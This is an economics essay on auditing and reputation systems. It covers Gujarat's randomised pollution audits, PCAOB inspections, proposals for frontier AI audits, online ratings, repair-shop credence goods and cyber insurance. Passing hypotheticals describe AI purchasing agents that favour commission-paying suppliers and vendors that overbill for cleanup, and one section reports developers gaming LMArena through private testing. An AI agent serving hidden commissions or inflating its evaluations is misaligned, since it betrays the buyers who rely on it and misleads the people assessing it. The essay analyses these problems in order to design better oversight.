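In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

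The regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

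- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment:** A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- **Repeat measurements:** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges could not compete for the same audits.
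- **Bonuses:** In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants still audited under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

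### How the auditors and plants responded

Under the old rules, auditors reported around 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were. The false readings often fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the difference was striking:

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings that auditors reported as legal over those the colleges found legal, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
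| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Some false reporting remained. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors.

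About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules made the estimated reduction larger. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

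The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when pollution was slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behaviour where the results led to serious penalties. An AI vendor would similarly have little reason to improve after a bad audit if its customers never saw the result and no regulator acted on it.

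### Why the parts are hard to separate

The researchers introduced assignment, payment and repeat measurements together, to the same plants. They would have needed many more plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on each other. If the pool had paid auditors while plants still chose them, a lenient auditor would have attracted more work. Without checks, auditors might have taken the higher pay without doing better audits. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, the deterrent effect of repeat measurements would have had to outweigh the work that a reputation for leniency would bring.

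When the bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonuses helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. The bonuses can't explain the whole effect, because auditors had already reported more pollution under the new rules in the first year. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those readings too.

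The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to bribe the people who checked them.

### Public inspection of company auditors in the United States

American companies still choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, but a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), checks some of the auditors' work. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It registers audit firms and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Fees on listed companies and brokers pay for most of this, so an audit firm cannot choose a cheaper inspector.

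Inspectors still find a lot of weak work. In 2023, the PCAOB reported that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024, the figure fell to 39% overall and 20% at the four largest firms. These rates don't apply to all audits, because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones. An audit with too little evidence can also reach the right conclusion. But the rates show how often a finished audit can look acceptable to investors and still fail a closer inspection.

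Inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors examine local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection were more likely than those in the refusing countries to warn that a client might go out of business, and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Inspections can help even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor, though nobody has tested whether they would help as much as all of Gujarat's changes together.

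### Who would choose, pay and check AI auditors

The main proposals for AI audits concern the companies that develop the most powerful models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with access to confidential information. Its lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation. The paper proposes an accreditation programme, a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. It lists insurers, business customers, industry levies and funds run by a regulator as possible ways to pay for audits, but recommends none because there is so little evidence. Gujarat is one of the few places where anyone has tested an alternative to companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

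In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would make such audits compulsory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". OpenAI supports the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

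Anthropic has circulated a competing draft in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). They could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them, according to Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

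| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | State regulator | Engineering colleges |
| US company audits | The company | The company | States license accountants; the PCAOB registers firms | PCAOB |
| Brundage and colleagues | Undecided, but with limits on shopping around | Undecided | Accreditation programme | New body like the PCAOB |
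| FRONTIER Act | The developer, among licensed organisations | Presumably the developer | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft | Presumably the developer | The developer may pay | Nobody | No standards for Commerce to enforce |

States have considered similar schemes. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and given developers of certified systems some protection against injury lawsuits. TRUSTe's record with children's websites suggests that the state would have to check those organisations closely. Both federal proposals would override some state laws on AI audits.

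Anthropic's draft allows developers to pay evaluators if the payment does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act applies the same rule to a separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The rule bans bonuses for clean reports, but a developer can still hire someone else the next year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Gujarat's old system worked much like this, even though its auditors needed a licence.

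After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, and its head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Verifiers might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. They would also have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would still choose its verifier. Jim Germer, in the trade publication Accounting Today, objects that the bill lacks "truly independent verification".

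Both bills concern catastrophic risks, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so neither would help a manufacturer whose purchasing agent overpays for boxes. But an industry body or a group of large buyers could use Gujarat's method for ordinary agents without waiting for Congress. Either could assign each vendor a tester, pay the testers from a common fund and have a second tester repeat a fifth of the test orders.

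It is less clear that buyers should decide which agents get tested. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) argues that sellers should usually request certification, because the request itself signals quality: a vendor that knows its agent is poor would not bother. This is a reason to let vendors decide whether to apply, but they could apply to a central body that then picks the tester.

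### Cost, expertise, secrecy and independence

Duflo and colleagues estimate that better audits in Gujarat added about $1,300 in costs per plant, including some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though they call these figures far from definitive. A flat audit fee could be a heavy burden on small AI vendors. If an audit costs $50,000 and repeat tests add $10,000, a vendor with 2,000 customers pays $30 per customer, while one with 20 customers pays $3,000. A levy based on revenue would spread the cost more evenly, but large vendors would subsidise their competitors' audits.

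Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models. Many of their organisations specialise, for example in deception or biological risks, so random assignment could easily send the wrong expert. It would be more sensible to choose at random among qualified auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

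A developer may reasonably object to showing its training methods to an auditor it did not choose, especially one that also works for its rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar precautions but require the report to describe any important limits on access. Testing a finished agent with disguised orders often requires no access to secrets. The vendor also can't prepare for the test, whereas plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates and could have cut their pollution for the day.

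Paying auditors from a central fund doesn't by itself make them independent. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid publishing criticism because they need developers to give them access to future models. The fund wouldn't remove this pressure unless developers also had to give access to whichever evaluator it assigned. If the fund relied on voluntary donations from a few AI companies, those companies could threaten to stop paying, which a compulsory levy would prevent. A fund also wouldn't help much if the same investor owned large stakes in both the developer and the auditor. The AI Underwriting Company, which employs two contributors to the Brundage paper, combines certification with insurance, so its independence depends on both businesses.

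Staff who move between auditors and inspectors can undermine the checks too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of the audits PCAOB inspectors planned to review. KPMG got the lists through former PCAOB employees it had hired, and its staff went back over those audits before the inspectors arrived. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and their auditors. The people who choose which tests to repeat would need one as well, because an auditor who knew their choices in advance could be careful on only those tests.

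## Ratings on online labour markets

Buyers who rate a seller after a job do not depend on that seller for income, so ratings avoid the main weakness of Gujarat's old audits. But ratings cover only what buyers noticed. Much of the best evidence on ratings comes from online labour markets, websites where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming or data entry. A firm choosing among unfamiliar AI agents is in a similar position to these employers.

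### When a good record keeps a seller honest

Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, points out that basic economic theory would predict an uphill battle for online marketplaces, given Akerlof's argument about hidden quality. Ratings help because a seller who cheats today may lose business later. Honesty pays if

chance that cheating shows up in the record × (future profit with a good record − future profit after starting again) > gain from cheating now.

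Suppose a freelance bookkeeper can save $300 worth of time by skipping the checks on one job. The bookkeeper's good record is worth $6,000 in future profit. If a bad review ruined it, the bookkeeper could open a new account under another name and earn $1,000. Getting caught would therefore cost $5,000, so the chance of exposure has to be above 6% to deter cheating. If a new account would earn $5,000, the chance has to be above 30%. Ratings would not deter a bookkeeper who plans to retire next month.

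A rating system therefore works best when newcomers earn much less than sellers with a good record. This is hard on honest newcomers, because buyers cannot tell them from cheats who have just changed their names.

### What a first rating did for new workers

*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013) describes an experiment on oDesk, a large online labour market. Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs, and 3,767 workers applied asking for $3 an hour or less. She offered jobs to 952 of them, chosen at random. Those who did the work received a public rating from one to five, based on their measured performance. Most also received a short, vague comment typical of oDesk. In half of the group, workers who scored at least four instead received a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality.

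| Workers | Treatment | Found other work within two months | Average earnings from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to oDesk | No job offer | 12% | $10 |
| New to oDesk | Job, rating and vague comment | 30% | $27 |
| Experienced | No job offer | 55% | $121 |
| Experienced | Job, rating and vague comment | 53% | $101 |
| Experienced | Job, rating and chance of a detailed comment | 69% | $187 |

A first rating helped new workers a lot, but the detailed comments did not help them significantly more than the vague ones. Experienced workers gained only from the detailed comments, presumably because employers learned little from one more good rating. Detailed comments also hurt workers who had performed poorly.

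The rating seems to have mattered more than the work experience. The prospects of the workers Pallais hired improved as soon as their evaluations became public, but not before then, when other employers could see only that she had hired them.

Hiring a worker cost Pallais $16.64 on average and raised that worker's other earnings by about $20 within two months and $66 within six. An ordinary employer would pay this cost but not get the benefit, because any competitor can read the rating and hire the worker. Employers therefore try out too few newcomers. The first firm to test a new AI agent carefully has the same problem, because publishing the results mostly helps other buyers.

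Newcomers could compensate employers by charging less. But *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) reports that the new freelancers it surveyed believed employers would take a low price as a sign of poor work, and that few offered one.

### How ratings drifted up to five stars

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines almost a decade of ratings on a large online labour market. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose on four other marketplaces, including a home-sharing site and a second labour market.

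Ratings may have risen partly because freelancers got better. To separate this from softer grading, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. By 2016 the model predicted an average of 4.25 stars, but employers were giving 4.86. This implies that about two-thirds of the increase came from softer grading. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

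Employers were more candid in private. For a time, the marketplace also asked them whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show anyone the answer. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said "definitely not", 28% publicly gave the freelancer four stars or more. Employers almost never praised a freelancer in private and gave a bad rating in public.

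In March 2015 the marketplace started publishing the private scores. It showed only averages, updated after every five new scores, so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score. The scores started rising at once, although the tone of the written comments barely changed. Since freelancers could not easily retaliate, Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers raised their scores because they did not want to harm freelancers. Freelancers may also have started asking for high scores once those scores mattered. The average effect was only about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, so the experiment explains why ratings inflate better than it explains how much they inflate.

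A simple calculation of buyers' losses, based on the paper's model, assumes that half of the freelancers succeed at 80% of jobs and the other half at 20%. It also assumes that an employer sees only whether a freelancer's last rating was good or bad.

| Dissatisfied employers who give a good rating anyway | Chance of success after a good rating | Chance of success after a bad rating |
|---|---|---|
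| None | 68% | 32% |
| Half | 56% | 32% |
| All | 50% | No bad ratings |

As ratings inflate, good ratings become uninformative, but bad ones stay informative as long as somebody still gives them. Filippas and colleagues suggest that inflation reinforces itself, because a three-star rating hurts a freelancer more once nearly everyone has five stars. Their formal model does not capture this effect, because it allows only two ratings and the pay gap between well-rated and badly rated freelancers shrinks as undeserved good ratings spread.

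Buyers may be less reluctant to criticise an AI agent than to criticise a freelancer who needs the work. Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation in ratings of products such as films, where the rater has no personal relationship with the seller. Buyers might still rate a small vendor more generously out of sympathy if its founder answers every complaint.

### Adding refunds to ratings on eBay

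eBay used to let sellers rate their buyers, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. In May 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that overall quality on the marketplace improved. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) also found an improvement and attribute it mainly to sellers behaving better. Sellers with poor ratings before the change tended to improve, though they still did worse than the others.

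eBay also gives badges to sellers with good records, and later added a buyer protection programme, which refunds buyers if an item does not arrive or does not match its description. *Reputation and Regulations* examines how the two worked together. With buyer protection in place, buyers paid less extra for a seller with a badge, as one would expect if a refund makes the seller's record less important. But sellers' quality rose and more of the bad sellers left. The paper estimates that buyer protection raised total welfare, the combined gains of buyers and sellers, by 2.9%.

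Refunds can deter poor work by sellers who have no reason to protect their ratings. A bookkeeper about to retire no longer needs a good reputation, but would still mind losing the payment for the last job. Refunds have this effect only if the marketplace takes the money back from the seller.

Buyer protection can also backfire. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese marketplace similar to eBay, and found that stronger protection was associated with worse evaluations of sellers. They argue that protected buyers trust sellers more readily, which attracts dishonest sellers and can encourage more cheating. Even on eBay, buyers can get a refund only if they notice the problem.

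### What customers of repair shops can see

Car repair shows how much a satisfied customer can miss. The economist Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable on a used Subaru, drained some of its coolant, and took it to 40 garages. He told each garage that the car sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. According to Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), 27 garages found the loose cable, but only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that were clearly unnecessary, such as a new starter motor. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reports that more than half of the repairs carried out in Schneider's study were unnecessary.

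At least 16 garages must have found the cable without mentioning the coolant. Their customers would have driven away in cars that started, and many would have left five-star ratings. A garage that replaced a good battery might also have earned five stars.

Schneider tested whether the prospect of repeat business, rather than online ratings, made mechanics more honest. The researchers posed as customers who might come back on some visits and as one-time customers on others, but this made no significant difference. A mechanic has little reason to fear losing a customer who will never find out about the dishonesty. This also helps explain why under-treatment persisted in the laboratory markets even when buyers could recognise sellers.

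In some markets, customers reward firms for giving them the result they want, even when it is wrong. California requires regular emissions tests for cars, which private firms carry out. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. Reputation therefore gave firms a strong incentive to pass cars, including some that polluted too much. Ratings of an AI customer-service agent could create a similar problem if customers give it five stars for refunds that the business did not owe them.

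### Ratings that did predict fair prices

Ratings can still help buyers judge a credence good if sellers who are good at the visible parts of the job also tend to be honest about the rest. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested this with computer repair shops in Berlin. They loosened the memory modules in identical laptops, a fault a technician can fix by pushing the modules back in, and sent the laptops to 58 shops. Every shop fixed the fault. Shops rated above the median charged €43 on average, and the others charged €60.

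Customers had mostly rated shops on things they could judge. Unfriendly staff and failed repairs best explained the number of stars. Friendly shops apparently also charged more honestly. In an earlier round in other German cities, some undercover customers offered a plausible but wrong diagnosis or a price limit based on it. Shops with bad reviews took the most advantage of this.

The Berlin result is barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had predicted its direction. It also concerns price. Customers can compare their bill with what friends paid, but nothing alerts them to low coolant. The two repair studies are therefore compatible, since ratings may help buyers avoid overcharging but do little about faults the seller never mentions.

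Which reviews a site shows also matters. Yelp's software recommended only 23% of the reviews of these shops and set the rest aside as less reliable. Shops with more positive reviews tended to have lower prices when Yelp had recommended those reviews, but higher prices when it had not. Some of the positive reviews it rejected were probably fake. Any rating system for AI agents will need a similar filter, and language models have made convincing fake reviews much easier to write.

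### How developers can climb an AI leaderboard

The best-known ratings of AI systems are leaderboards, which rank models. On LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. Hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a familiar brand. But many voters cannot check a difficult answer, so they may prefer a confident, neatly formatted answer to a correct one.

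In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick specially tuned for conversation reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard. The version that the public could download later placed 32nd, so buyers who had relied on the first score had used a rating of a product they could not get.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that such tuning was part of a broader problem. LMArena let developers test models privately before release and publish only the scores they liked, and Meta had tested 27 private versions before launching Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. A model with a true 20-point lead wins only about 53% of votes against its rival, but 20 extra points can move a model up several places when the leading models are close together.

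Large developers also received far more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together got 30%. In an experiment, adding this kind of data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena's operators replied that private testing was a published policy open to every developer, and that it helped developers learn which version people preferred. They also objected that the related test was a separate automated benchmark, not the leaderboard. Both points are valid but limited. If the site ranks a released model only on new votes, picking the best of 27 scores no longer inflates its rating. Tuning a model to please voters still raises its rating, though, and a developer that can make 27 attempts will do it better than one that can make two.

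The company behind LMArena now sells evaluation services to AI developers, so it earns money from firms it ranks, much as credit-rating agencies do.

### Shared reputation records for agents

A leaderboard ranks models on short questions, whereas a buyer wants to know how a particular agent has performed for other customers. ERC-8004, a technical proposal first published in August 2025, would keep such records on Ethereum, a public database that many computers maintain jointly. It describes three registries:

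- The **identity registry** gives each agent a permanent number linked to a description of what it does and how to reach it.
- The **reputation registry** stores customers' scores, with optional links to details such as proof of payment.
- The **validation registry** stores the results of checks by third parties, who might, for example, repeat the agent's work.

Because no single marketplace owns the records, an agent could take its reputation from one marketplace to another, and a marketplace could not quietly delete bad reviews. Pallais's results suggest that a portable reputation would help good newcomers most, since they would need to earn a first rating only once.

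The obvious threat to these ratings is fake customers, because the rules stop an agent's owner from rating it directly but the owner can open other accounts. Suppose 40 real customers give an agent an average of 60 out of 100. If the owner adds 160 fake scores of 100, the average rises to 92. Requiring proof of payment does not help much when the owner can pay itself and get the money back. The proposal acknowledges this problem and lets users decide whose scores to count. A large buyer could count only scores from companies it knows, but a small one would probably need a ranking service to choose for it.

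The validation registry could in principle cover qualities that customers cannot judge. But the agent's owner requests the check and names the validator, so a vendor could look for a lenient one, as plants did in Gujarat. The proposal leaves payment and penalties for validators to separate schemes.

It also makes identities transferable. A vendor could build a good record and sell it to someone with a worse agent. This weakens the threat of losing future business, because a vendor that plans to leave the market can sell its reputation when it leaves.

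### Updates and old scores

Even without a sale, an update can replace the agent while leaving its old score in place. Suppose an agent has an average of 4.8 stars from 10,000 customers, and the vendor then switches to a cheaper model that averages only 3 stars. After another 1,000 ratings, the overall average is still 4.6. This lowers the cost of cheating in the first formula, because the old ratings keep the average high for months.

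The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied dealt with a milder form of this problem by displaying a freelancer's score for the past six months more prominently than the lifetime score. Six months is too long for an agent that changes every few weeks. A separate score for each version would be more accurate, but every update would then leave the agent with no ratings, and a vendor could erase bad reviews by releasing a trivial update.

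Showing both scores would avoid the worst of this. Buyers could judge the current version by its own ratings if it had enough of them, and otherwise by the ratings of the vendor's earlier versions. They could also see whether a vendor had repeatedly made its agent worse after collecting good reviews. But vendors would have to report every change, including changes another company made to the underlying model, which they may not know about.

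### Rare failures in a pooled record

An important advantage of an AI agent over a freelancer is that its track record can reveal rare mistakes. A freelance bookkeeper might do 150 jobs a year, too few to reveal a mistake that happens once in several hundred. A single version of a popular agent can do millions of tasks.

The food manufacturer would need about 600 spot checks to find an error that occurs once in 200 orders. If 600 customers each spent twenty minutes checking one random order, at least one of them would very probably find the error. If 1,000 customers each checked ten, they would find about 50 errors and could put the error rate between roughly 0.4% and 0.6%, which is precise enough to tell this agent from a competitor that fails twice as often. Customers would have to report correct orders as well as errors, and choose which orders to check before knowing how they turned out.

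Pooled records could also reveal disloyalty. One manufacturer cannot tell whether its agent chose a supplier for the commission or for a legitimate reason. Across 5,000 purchases by many customers, though, it would be suspicious if the agent chose commission-paying suppliers 70% of the time when their price, quality and delivery times matched those of the alternatives. The customers would have good evidence that the commission had affected some purchases, even if nobody could tell which ones.

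Usually only the vendor can see all of these records, and it has little reason to publish a pattern that would drive customers away. Customers could pool their own copies of the logs through a trade association, which could remove company names and confidential prices before comparing the logs. Customers that compete with each other may be reluctant to share even redacted logs, and some could read the published results without contributing, so the association might have to limit the results to members that supply data.

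## Cyber insurance and the new AI exclusions

An insurer sees failures at many customers and loses money when those failures lead to claims, so it has a reason to make its customers more careful. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and similar incidents, have tried to do this since the late 1990s, with mixed results. Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from coverage instead.

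### How an insurer could improve quality

Insurance on its own tends to make people less careful. The vendor in the liability example could prevent $600,000 of harm a year by spending $200,000 on testing. If an insurer pays 90% of its damages, testing saves the vendor only $60,000, so it skips the tests. But the tests would save the insurer $540,000. If the insurer cuts the premium by $300,000 for vendors that test, both save money, provided the insurer can check that the tests took place.

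Insurers can also turn away risky applicants, require specific precautions, inspect customers and study past claims to learn which precautions work. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff count these activities as a form of regulation.

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012) argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. Their example in a condensed version for the Cato Institute is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars and also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. An individual owner has no reason to pay for that benefit to others, but an insurer that covers thousands of cars does, and insurers often took 20% off the premium for cars that had one. Car insurers also fund crash tests, and pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills. They also cite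 some direct evidence from workplace insurance, where tying premiums to an employer's injury record has improved safety, especially at larger firms.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that most of this only limits the carelessness that insurance itself causes. Suppose a firm would lose $100,000 a year without insurance. With insurance it becomes less careful and its losses rise to $140,000, until the insurer's conditions bring them down to $110,000. The conditions help, but losses are still higher than they would be without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurers often push losses below the uninsured level, as a regulator would aim to do, and for that reason they criticise proposals to make insurance compulsory for harms caused by AI.

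Cyber insurance is a good test case for this dispute because people expected so much of it. In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that every organisation would buy it and that discounts would lead them to choose secure products.

### From audits to questionnaires

The first cyber insurers had almost no data. Woods and Wolff quote Ty Sagalow, who helped design AIG's early policy, on how his team priced an attack that shuts down a website. The team compared the attack to a fire, asked some technology executives how often it might happen, and arrived at what he called "a complete guess".

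These insurers did inspect their customers, though. AIG gave a 25% discount to firms whose security had passed an outside audit. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping clients avoid losses.

As more insurers entered the market, questionnaires largely replaced the audits. For *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price. Larger clients often answered questions in a meeting instead of filling in a questionnaire. One underwriter said a firm could buy cover without naming the suppliers its systems depended on. Brokers sent clients to the insurers with the easiest applications. Since brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, they also had more reason to negotiate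 for broad cover than for a cheaper policy with strict security conditions.

Premiums barely reflected customers' security either. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined 235 documents that cyber insurers had filed with US regulators, and found that 45% of the pricing formulas ignored security altogether. Where discounts existed, they were small. Woods and Moore compare them to cheap cinema tickets for students, which don't persuade anyone to go to university. If a firm pays a $20,000 premium and a monitoring system costs $40,000 a year, a 10% discount covers a twentieth of the system's cost, so it will only persuade a firm that was about to buy the system anyway.

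Insurers rarely enforced security conditions. In the first case of its kind, Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had left systems on factory settings and without security updates, contrary to what it had stated in its application. Many people in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated the security condition out of the contract.

Insurers had more success after an attack. By their own assessment, all nine underwriters reduced losses by providing lawyers and investigators. It makes sense that insurers would concentrate on this, because a smaller loss is easier to observe than a prevented attack. Their interests may conflict with the customer's, however, because an insurer might favour a public statement that reduces a fine it would have to pay, even if the statement damages the customer's reputation.

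This loose approach was profitable for years. In 2018, the median US cyber insurer had a loss ratio (the cost of claims as a share of premiums) of 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance in general, according to figures from the broker Aon that Woods and Wolff cite.

### What ransomware did to insurers

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. From about 2018, gangs used it against firms of every size and demanded ever larger sums. Woods and Wolff's data on large US cyber insurers show what happened to loss ratios:

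| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| AXA | 57% | 66% | 98% | 87% | 66% |
| Hartford | 16% | 32% | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all listed insurers | 25% | 33% | 57% | 73% | 51% |

AIG's claims cost more than it collected in premiums two years in a row, while the epidemic barely affected Hartford. The data don't show whether Hartford chose its customers better, sold narrower cover or got lucky.

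Insurers raised prices sharply in 2021. Chubb's premiums and market share imply that US cyber premiums grew from about $2 billion in 2018 to $7 billion in 2022, partly because more firms bought cover. Some insurers also refused to cover firms that lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) or software that monitors computers for intruders. Newer insurers scanned applicants' systems over the internet instead of relying on what applicants told them.

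Insurers had little evidence for their new rules at first. One told researchers that its 2020 overhaul of its approach to ransomware came "from my understanding and not from real data".

### Did the required controls reduce claims?

The median loss ratio fell from 73% to 51% in 2022. A 43% increase in premiums would have produced the same fall with no change in claims, so the fall doesn't show that the controls worked. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the ransomware gangs, and think it is too early to credit the insurers' demands.

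One technology-focused insurer reported that ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020 after it warned customers about weaknesses that gangs were exploiting. The warnings may well have helped, because each told a firm about a specific weakness in its own systems. But the figure is self-reported and has no comparison group. An insurer could get better evidence by sending a new type of warning to a random half of its customers first and comparing the two halves' claims a few months later.

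Even controls that protect each customer may not reduce crime overall. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that ransoms paid by insurers finance more attacks, which lead more firms to buy insurance.

The years when insurers relied on questionnaires support Abraham and Schwarcz's view. Insurers could have asked more of their customers but mostly didn't, because a customer could always find a competitor that asked for less. The years after 2020 show that insurers can impose real requirements once most of them are losing money at the same time. It would be better for insurers to set such requirements for AI agents before widespread losses occur.

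### What repairers charged insured customers

Insurance can also change how the seller behaves. *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (University of Cologne, 2016) describes an experiment that Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter ran in Austria before their study of repair shops in Berlin. They took identical computers with a destroyed memory module to 61 randomly chosen repair shops. The repair should take no more than half an hour. At some shops the customer asked for a receipt, and at the others the customer also mentioned that insurance would cover the bill.

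| | No insurance mentioned | Insurance mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | €70.17 | €128.68 |
| Average working time, where the invoice stated it | 33 minutes | 61 minutes |

Repair shops charged 83% more when customers mentioned insurance in a single sentence. Longer working time accounted for about 70% of the difference. In five cases, shops also made unnecessary repairs for insured customers, and those bills averaged about €201. When 15 shops were later asked why insured customers pay more, most chose the answer that these customers worry less about costs because somebody else is paying.

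The details on working time come from only 27 invoices, and the experiment had no insurer that might have questioned the bill. A real insurer could refuse to pay for an hour's work on a half-hour job, but only if it knew how long the job should take, which is often unclear for an AI agent's work. Suppose the food manufacturer's policy covers cleaning up after its purchasing agent's mistakes. If the vendor does this work and charges by the hour or by computing time, it has the same temptation to overbill as the repair shops, and the manufacturer has little reason to complain.

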